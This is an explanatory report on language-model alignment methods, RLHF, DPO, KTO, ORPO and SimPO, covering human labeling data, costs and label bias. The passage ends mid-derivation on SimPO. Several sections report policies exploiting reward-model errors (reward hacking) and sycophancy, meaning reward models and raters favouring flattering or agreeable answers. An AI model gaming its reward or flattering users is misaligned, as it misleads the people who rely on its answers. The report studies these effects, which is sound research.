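# Aligning language models with and without a reward model: data requirements, human involvement, control and robustness

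## What are the two approaches, and what does each take from people?

In pre-training, a developer trains a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. The resulting large language model holds a great deal of knowledge, but predicting the next word is a different task from doing what a user wants. Given a question, the model may well continue with more questions. Alignment, in the narrow sense common among model developers, is the further training that turns this model into an assistant that follows instructions, is truthful and avoids causing harm.

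The best-known way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's answers. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Other methods leave out the reward model. Some of them still need large numbers of human judgements, while others use almost none. A developer can also keep the reward model and replace the human judges. Removing the reward model therefore saves computation and engineering, but it does not by itself reduce human work, which depends on how many human judgements the method uses.

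Papers on alignment often use the reinforcement learning term "policy" for the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them, much as in pre-training but on a small, carefully chosen collection. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain why developers rarely stop there. Good answers are slow and expensive to write, and there is no single correct answer to copy for qualities such as tone, safety or creativity. Most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

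The next stage, reward-model training, exploits that. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one, which gives a preference pair. Turning such choices into scores requires an assumption about how scores and choices relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

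Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference between the scores matters. A single score from a reward model therefore has no meaning on its own, since preference pairs can only establish the difference between two scores.

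Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first answer and 1.31 if they picked the second, so an unlikely choice changes the scores more than a likely one. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of predicting words.

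In the last stage the policy trains against those scores. The developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$D$ is a collection of prompts, and $y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the policy produces the answer. The first term is the average score that the reward model gives the policy's own answers. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from the SFT stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

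A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. Suppose training makes an answer four times as likely as it was under the reference model. The penalty on that answer is $\beta \log 4$, or about $1.39\beta$. If the answer scores one point higher, that gain easily outweighs the penalty of 0.14 points when $\beta$ is 0.1, but not the penalty of 1.39 points when $\beta$ is 1.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason matters more for what follows, because a reward model is only an estimate, and a policy trained hard enough against it will exploit its errors.

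Because text consists of discrete words, developers cannot directly differentiate the score with respect to the policy's parameters. They usually use a reinforcement-learning algorithm instead. For a long time this was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers, scores them, and raises the probability of the better ones in small steps. Each episode is short for reinforcement learning, with one prompt, one answer and one score.

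The answers in this stage are on-policy data, meaning that the current policy generates them. Offline data are a fixed collection of answers that existed before training began, often from an earlier version of the model or from a different model. People cannot judge every new answer during a training run, so the reward model scores answers that no person has read. But the human comparisons behind those scores are mostly offline, and the scores become extrapolations as the policy moves away from the model whose answers people compared.

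Methods that train only on a fixed set of pairs have a different difficulty. The pairs do not include what the policy would produce as it changes, so training never corrects those outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the survey of the same title) lists this among the leading explanations for the small advantage that several comparisons have found for reinforcement learning. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives some theoretical support for that advantage. It treats alignment as recovering an ideal model from pairwise choices, and derives a better error guarantee for an objective close to RLHF than for one close to the offline alternative. That result assumes, among other things, that the ideal model is among those the developer can train.

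### Where people entered InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a close relative of the first ChatGPT, is now a historical system, but its developers documented the human side of RLHF in unusual detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts, with a rough cut-off of 6 out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech. Of the 19 labelers who later answered an anonymous survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

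The training data divided as follows.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Submitted by customers | Human work on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | None |

A ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,207 rankings yield somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But the pairs within one ranking are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process each ranking as a unit.

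The fine-tuning figure of 12,725, by contrast, overstates the number of separate pieces of writing, because the researchers often built several training examples from a single labeler's instruction by combining it with different sets of worked examples. Most of the answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) on prompts written by labelers and 39 on prompts from customers. Validation used a further 1,653 written answers and 17,887 ranked prompts, and a count of training data does not include this human work.

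Later comparisons have not always separated labeled from unlabeled prompts. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports a total of 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT. That matches the sum of the table's three rows (77,076), which includes 31,144 prompts that no one labeled. People answered or ranked the other 45,932.

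Customers who tried early versions of the model in OpenAI's online test interface wrote most of the prompts for the two later stages. Labelers had to write most of the fine-tuning prompts themselves, because users seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They had labelers prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness during training, then reverse that order in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is aligned to this group of people, working under these instructions, and do not claim that it captures human values in general.

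The labels were noisy too. Training labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and most comparisons had only one labeler because of cost. In a test that split the labelers into five groups, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. So the reward models learned something that labelers share, and they matched labelers' choices about as often as labelers matched each other's. This was enough to change the final model's answers considerably. Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time.

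### Two savings, four combinations

A developer chooses whether to train a separate reward model and, independently, whether people supply the examples or labels. Each of the four combinations has a well-known method.

| | People supply the examples or labels | People supply few or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate reward model** | RLHF | RLHF with AI feedback |
| **No separate reward model** | DPO | SELF-ALIGN |

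Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on preference pairs with a single classification loss. This removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. In its standard form, DPO still requires the developer to sample two answers per prompt and have people choose between them, so switching to it does not by itself reduce the labeling work.

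In RLHF with AI feedback, by contrast, a language model replaces the people who judge the pairs. The developer still trains a reward model on those judgements, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes methods of this kind as changing the source of the labels but not the training objective. The most famous example, *Constitutional AI* by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), fits this description only partly, because it used AI judgements for harmlessness but kept human labels for helpfulness. A later system from Lee and colleagues at Google fits better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it as structurally identical to RLHF, with AI labels in place of human ones.

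SELF-ALIGN, the method of Sun and colleagues, makes both savings. The model answers prompts under a short list of written principles and then trains on its own answers. The whole process uses fewer than 300 lines of human-written text, so "few or none" in the table's heading means few, and people still had to write good principles.

The cells show each method as its inventors presented it. DPO's loss does not depend on who labels the pairs, so if an AI labels them, DPO belongs one cell to the right.

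Methods that score answers with automatic checks, such as unit tests for a program or a known final answer for a mathematics problem, need no learned reward model because the check itself produces the score. They work only for tasks whose answers a program can check, which excludes most of what people mean by helpful, tactful or harmless.

Developers now combine these methods freely. Lambert compares InstructGPT with Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024 that used roughly a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with automatic checks. Other language models wrote most of the instruction examples, and the preference stage used DPO. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, relies on automatic checks for most of its reinforcement learning, but the final stage also uses reward models for general preferences. By 2026 several developers were training a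 set of specialist models and then distilling them into one, which means training a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was distilled from nine specialists. A single system can therefore occupy several cells of the table at different stages, so a claim that it was trained "without a reward model" or "without human labels" needs to specify the stage.

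## Why do some developers avoid reward models and human-written instructions?

Developers who drop the reward model mostly want simpler and more stable training. Those who drop human data want to avoid the expense and delay of collecting it and to keep its flaws out of their models.

### Buying preference data

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, gives one of the few public accounts of how AI companies buy human judgements. A developer first needs a vendor, a company that recruits and manages labelers. Vendors can organize a limited number of people, so they favor large budgets and well-known customers, and a newcomer may have to wait. The developer and vendor then agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. The developer must book labelers weeks ahead for skills in high demand, such as mathematics and programming.

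The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches. Lambert gives the example of a small contract that costs about $500,000 over six weeks, an average of about $83,000 a week. The developer spends the first weeks on calibration, inspecting the labels, adjusting the instructions and expecting to discard much of the data. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. But the batches arrive whether or not the developer is ready, and a team without a working training pipeline pays people to compare answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on data that is never used to train a final model.

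Developers cannot avoid this rush by buying preference data early and storing it, because the data becomes outdated. Labelers compare answers from a particular version of the model. Once training has changed the model, it makes different mistakes, and the old pairs contain little information about them. Lambert therefore recommends loosely on-policy pairs, whose answers come from the current family of models but not necessarily the latest version. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta did this for its chat model, collecting more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and using newer versions of the model to generate the answers for later batches.

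*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why collecting more comparisons of the old answers does not solve the problem. If the reward model cannot reproduce human judgement exactly, training makes it as accurate as possible on the answers in its dataset, at the expense of other answers. When the policy begins to write differently, a different reward model would fit the new answers better. RLHF may then miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of the old answers.

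DPO can also work poorly when its training answers come from a different model. *CroCo* (2026), a study of DPO across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs of such answers. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, while pairs built from EuroLLM's own answers did better in 10 of 14 settings. However, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that a model's own answers do not always help, and concluded that the mismatch between data and model may not be the main factor. A developer can also generate new pairs during DPO training, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that a person or a reward model must then judge them frequently, which brings back one of the things the developer hoped to avoid.

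Labels also go out of date when the rules change. A written safety rule has no effect on RLHF until people turn it into examples or comparisons. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular so quickly that governments issued urgent safety rules while hardly any matching training data existed. Multi-stage reinforcement learning adds to the delay. Training only on the new examples may make the model forget older abilities, and retraining on everything is expensive.

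They propose training the model directly from the written rules. In their own tests, however, ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations written by another language model achieved most of the same safety gain, though it led to more needless refusals and a greater loss of general ability. Much of the delay therefore comes from having people make the data, and a developer can shorten it without a new training method.

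### Disagreement and bias in the labels

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The disagreements may not all be mistakes that cancel out in a large dataset. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual labels in two datasets and found that annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference.

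The researchers then read samples of the disputes. Answer length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. In one dispute, about whether gold or silver makes the better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Neither preference is a mistake, so more careful labeling would not resolve the dispute. Reward models trained on these labels still scored one answer clearly higher in disputed pairs, much as they did in undisputed ones.

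Individual annotators are also inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined cases where the same annotator had rated two very similar items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases in the PRISM dataset and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. These figures probably overstate the inconsistency in preference pairs, since people find it easier to compare two answers than to rate one on a scale. The PluriHarms figure is also based on only seven pairs of prompts.

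Random disagreement averages out to some extent, but a bias that most labelers share does not. A preference for long answers is among the best-documented shared biases. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. They chose the better document 67% of the time. But the better documents were usually longer, so the researchers generated new versions of the worse documents that were longer than the better ones, and had lawyers compare the pairs again. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing, or 11 of the 17 percentage points, is associated with length. Not all of that is bias, since a thorough legal analysis often needs more words.

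Formatting seems to matter less. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models. After adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for other features of the text, the paper found that one standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more length with 8% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, this would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6% for bold text and 52.0% for length. However, a model can easily add bold text to every answer, so training could turn even a slight preference into constant use of bold text.

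Raters' preference for flattery now looks weaker and less uniform than it did a few years ago. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

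*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the winning answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. It was often largest when the user had a valid point. But when users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavored it. Because this bias toward agreement varies so much with who labels the answers and what instructions they get, developers may be able to reduce it by changing how they collect human labels, without giving them up.

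### The case against human-written instructions

Instruction data does not go stale in the same way, because a model can imitate a demonstration regardless of what it would currently write. Lambert describes buying such data as much less of a rush. The objections to it concern coverage and quality. A few dozen writers can think of only a limited number of tasks, and the short answers that InstructGPT's labelers wrote, mostly to their own prompts, prepare a model for only a narrow range of what people now ask a chatbot. Quality also varies from writer to writer, and supervised fine-tuning imitates the weak answers along with the good ones.

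Sun and colleagues say they developed SELF-ALIGN because of cost, uneven quality, and limited diversity and creativity, and they cite earlier work for these problems. Their method shows that it is still hard to cover a wide range of instructions when a model writes them. They started from 175 human-written prompts and added 20 hand-written categories of difficult question, such as questions that need real-time information, to make the model's instructions more varied.

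Some developers also wanted to avoid depending on models that others had already aligned. In 2023, a cheap alternative to writing instruction data was to train on an existing assistant's outputs. Alpaca trained on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, and Vicuna on conversations that users had held with ChatGPT. Neither project had to hire people to write answers, but both relied indirectly on the human work behind OpenAI's models. This approach also requires access to a suitable model. SELF-ALIGN therefore starts from a model that has only been pre-trained. It does not use other assistants' answers, though its written principles borrow from Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

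### The case against the reward model

RLHF with PPO usually keeps four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network. The value network predicts the score an answer will get, so that training can reinforce answers that score higher than predicted.

Suppose each network has 7 billion parameters. A frozen network takes about 14 gigabytes of memory, at two bytes per parameter. A network in training takes about 112 gigabytes, because a common setup needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. PPO trains the policy and the value network and keeps the reward model and the reference model frozen, which takes about 252 gigabytes in total. DPO trains the policy and keeps only a frozen reference model, which takes about 126 gigabytes, or half as much. Both totals leave out the memory for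 the text being processed.

Reinforcement learning is also slow and easy to destabilize. PPO must generate whole answers, one token at a time, before learning from them, while DPO trains on existing answers. Because the policy produces its own training data, one bad update can worsen the next batch of answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as complex and often unstable. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion, partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable. Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* that the theoretical guarantees of reinforcement learning assume a fixed reward in closed form, whereas a learned reward model is only a "moving, noisy proxy" for what people want.

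The engineering burden of reinforcement learning has shrunk since DPO appeared. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common alternative to PPO, has no value network. It samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. In the example above, GRPO would need one network in training and two frozen ones, or 140 gigabytes, only 11% more than DPO. Developers who train on mathematics and code with automatic checks need most of the reinforcement-learning machinery anyway. DPO mainly saves them the time spent generating answers and the work of building a reward model.

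Another complaint is that the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. Preference labels record which answer won but not why, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes, so the reward model may learn to reward the wrong feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. When that feature was jargon or vagueness, reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. Replacing human judges with language models doesn't easily fix this, because the language models chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

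Correcting one error in a reward can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted points for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. DPO has no separate reward network to exploit, but it learns from the same labels, so its implicit reward can pick up the same misleading cues. Over-optimization is possible with either method, and Lamparth and colleagues extend their analysis to DPO.

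### Why developers still pay for comparisons

DPO thus solves much of the engineering problem, but a developer who uses it with human labels still needs the vendors and the weeks of calibration. It also usually starts from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning, so it does not remove the need for instruction data.

Human comparisons are also hard to replace because judging answers is easier than writing them. As Lambert points out, a model can also learn from a well-labeled pair of wrong answers, provided one is less wrong. The lawyers recruited by Yang and colleagues took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two documents and 4.7 minutes to score one against a detailed checklist, and their comparisons identified the better document more often than their scores did. The study did not time them writing such documents, which would surely take far longer, and the lawyers may have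 compared documents faster partly by using length as a shortcut.

Companies also continue to pay for human comparisons to test their models. Lambert reports that Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

Judging answers becomes harder as models improve. In the later batches described in *Llama 2*, labelers marked many more pairs as nearly equal or were unsure which answer was better, because the improved model more often gave them two good answers.

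## How can a model learn from preference pairs without a reward model?

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons that RLHF uses to train a reward model. Its loss comes from the RLHF objective. For any reward, an exact formula gives the policy that maximizes this objective. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of that policy, so the policy can replace the reward model in the Bradley-Terry formula.

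### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For a single prompt $x$, call $\rho_\pi(y)=\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ the log-ratio of an answer. It is positive when the policy $\pi$ is likelier than the reference model to give that answer. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes the average of $r(x,y)-\beta\,\rho_\pi(y)$ over the policy's own answers. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimize:

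$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\rho_\pi(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

The next step folds the reward into the reference model. Multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which gives high-scoring answers more weight. The results no longer add up to 1, so divide them by their total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This produces a new probability distribution:

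$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize now equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with a score of 2 and B with a score of 1. The reference model gives A 20% and B 80%, and $\beta$ is 1. The weights are $0.2\times e^2=1.48$ and $0.8\times e^1=2.17$, which add up to 3.65. The best policy gives A a probability of $1.48/3.65$, or about 40%. This roughly doubles A's probability, but B is still more likely because the penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, which strongly favored B. If $\beta$ were 0.1, A's probability would be more than 99.9%.

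A developer cannot use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ answers of just 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\rho^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\rho^*(y)$ is the answer's log-ratio under the best policy, $\pi^*$. In the example, the first term is 0.70 for A and −0.30 for B, and $\log Z(x)$ is 1.30. Adding 1.30 to each first term gives the original scores of 2 for A and 1 for B.

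Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so they share the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. In the example, $0.70-(-0.30)$ already gives the correct difference of 1. With $y_w$ for the answer people chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected, the formula becomes

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho^*(y_w)-\beta\,\rho^*(y_l)\big)$$

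where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss, in which $\rho_\theta$ is the log-ratio under $\pi_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

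This is the loss used to train the reward model in RLHF, except that the score is now $\beta\,\rho_\theta(y)$, the policy's implicit reward. DPO thus still fits a reward model, but one computed from the policy and the reference model, which is the point of the DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

### What the derivation assumes

Replacing $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$ assumes that the network can represent the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. But their proof allows any probability distribution over answers, and a real network can produce only some of them. If the network can't represent the best policy, DPO finds the policy that best fits the labels among those it can represent. RLHF optimizes for the best balance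 of reward and penalty, which may lead to a different policy.

Liu and colleagues consider DPO most attractive when the policy can adequately capture people's preferences. DPO also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single score for each answer explains people's choices.

### One training step in numbers

At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model. Every log-ratio is zero, so the predicted preference is 50% for every pair and the loss is 0.69.

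Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen answer, and 0.37 times as likely to produce the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3. The predicted preference is $\sigma(0.3)$, or about 57%, and the loss is $-\log 0.574$, or about 0.55.

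The gradient for this pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-0.3)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. Both pushes have the same weight, $0.1\times0.426\approx0.043$. The weight depends on how wrong the current ranking is. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the margin would be −0.3 and the weight would rise to 0.057. With a margin of +3, it would drop to 0.005. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

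An answer's probability may not move in the direction it is pushed, because the same parameters produce both answers, which often share much of their wording. Raising the probability of one can therefore raise the other's too. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely.

The probabilities must change a lot before the predictions become confident. A prediction of 73% requires a margin of 1, which at $\beta=0.1$ means that the log-ratios differ by 10. The chosen answer must become about 22,000 times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was under the reference model. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, making each token in a 200-token answer about 5% more likely is enough.

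### Running DPO in practice

DPO works best when the reference model resembles the model that wrote the answers, but developers often reuse public preference data with answers from a model they do not have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers, then using it as the reference model. They did this for their dialogue experiment on Anthropic's public data.

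Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO took a few months to catch on after its release in May 2023, while developers worked out which data to use and found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, released that October, was the first of many popular models to use DPO.

Because the pairs are fixed, a developer can run the reference model over them once, save its log-probabilities and remove it from memory before training. By the earlier estimate for a model with 7 billion parameters, this would save 11% of memory, since the reference model takes up 14 of 126 gigabytes. Lambert estimates that it halves peak memory, which would be true if the two networks took up equal space.

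### KTO and single labels

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), trains a model on single answers that people have marked as good or bad, with no second answer for comparison. A thumbs-up button in a chat application collects this kind of label.

The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO judges an answer in a similar way. Writing $\rho$ again for the answer's log-ratio and $z_0$ for the reference point, the loss on one example is

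$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0))\big]\ \text{if good},\qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho))\big]\ \text{if bad}$$

The reference point $z_0$ represents the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Measuring this divergence directly requires generating new answers, which is slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let the developer compensate when one kind of label is rare.

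With $\beta$ at 0.1, $z_0$ at 1 and both weights at 1, a good answer with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of 0.475. Training can reduce this loss by making the answer more likely. But if training makes all answers of that kind more likely, $z_0$ also rises and cancels much of the reduction. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this effect forces the model to learn what makes the good answers good.

KTO can learn from existing preference pairs by splitting them into separate examples, with the chosen answers labeled good and the rejected ones bad. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO performed about as well as DPO or better on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge.

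In another test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the pairs, even with up to 90% of the good examples discarded. In a test on Mistral, KTO used only one answer per prompt from a public dataset, which cut the training data by 72%. The resulting model beat the dataset's own answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full data. The margins of error are almost four points, so this result shows only that KTO can roughly match DPO without pairs.

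These experiments support KTO's main advantage only indirectly, because the labels came from comparisons that annotators had already made. Thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users are cheaper and more plentiful, but users choose when to click, and their labels may be noisier.

KTO has some protection against noise. An example with a very high or very low implicit reward has almost no effect on its training, whereas DPO gives the most weight to the pairs it ranks most wrongly, including mislabeled ones. But KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

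KTO may also reduce the need for instruction data. The Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO. DPO without supervised fine-tuning produced much longer, rambling answers.

### ORPO and SimPO

Two other methods keep the preference pairs and remove the reference model. Neither reduces the number of comparisons.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), from Hong, Lee and Thorne's *ORPO* (2024), combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. They began by fine-tuning a small model only on the chosen answers in a preference dataset. The rejected answers became more likely too, since the model was learning the general style of both. ORPO therefore adds a penalty to the usual fine-tuning loss:

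$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to an answer's tokens. If $p$ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67. Their ratio is 1.5, $\sigma(\log 1.5)$ is 0.6, and the penalty before weighting is 0.51. Hong and colleagues gave the penalty a small weight, setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 for their Mistral models.

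ORPO needs no separate collection of written answers, because the fine-tuning term in its loss trains the model to imitate the chosen ones. The chosen answers therefore have to be good enough to imitate. DPO can learn from two bad answers if one is less bad, but ORPO would also train the model to imitate the better of the two. ORPO needs two passes through a network to score each pair, while DPO needs four, although DPO can avoid much of the extra computation by saving the reference model's log-probabilities.

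Simple preference optimization (SimPO) addresses a mismatch in DPO. The implicit reward measures how much likelier an answer has become, while a model generates text according to how likely the answer is now. An answer can gain a lot and still be less likely than its rival. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. They use that average as the reward:

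$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

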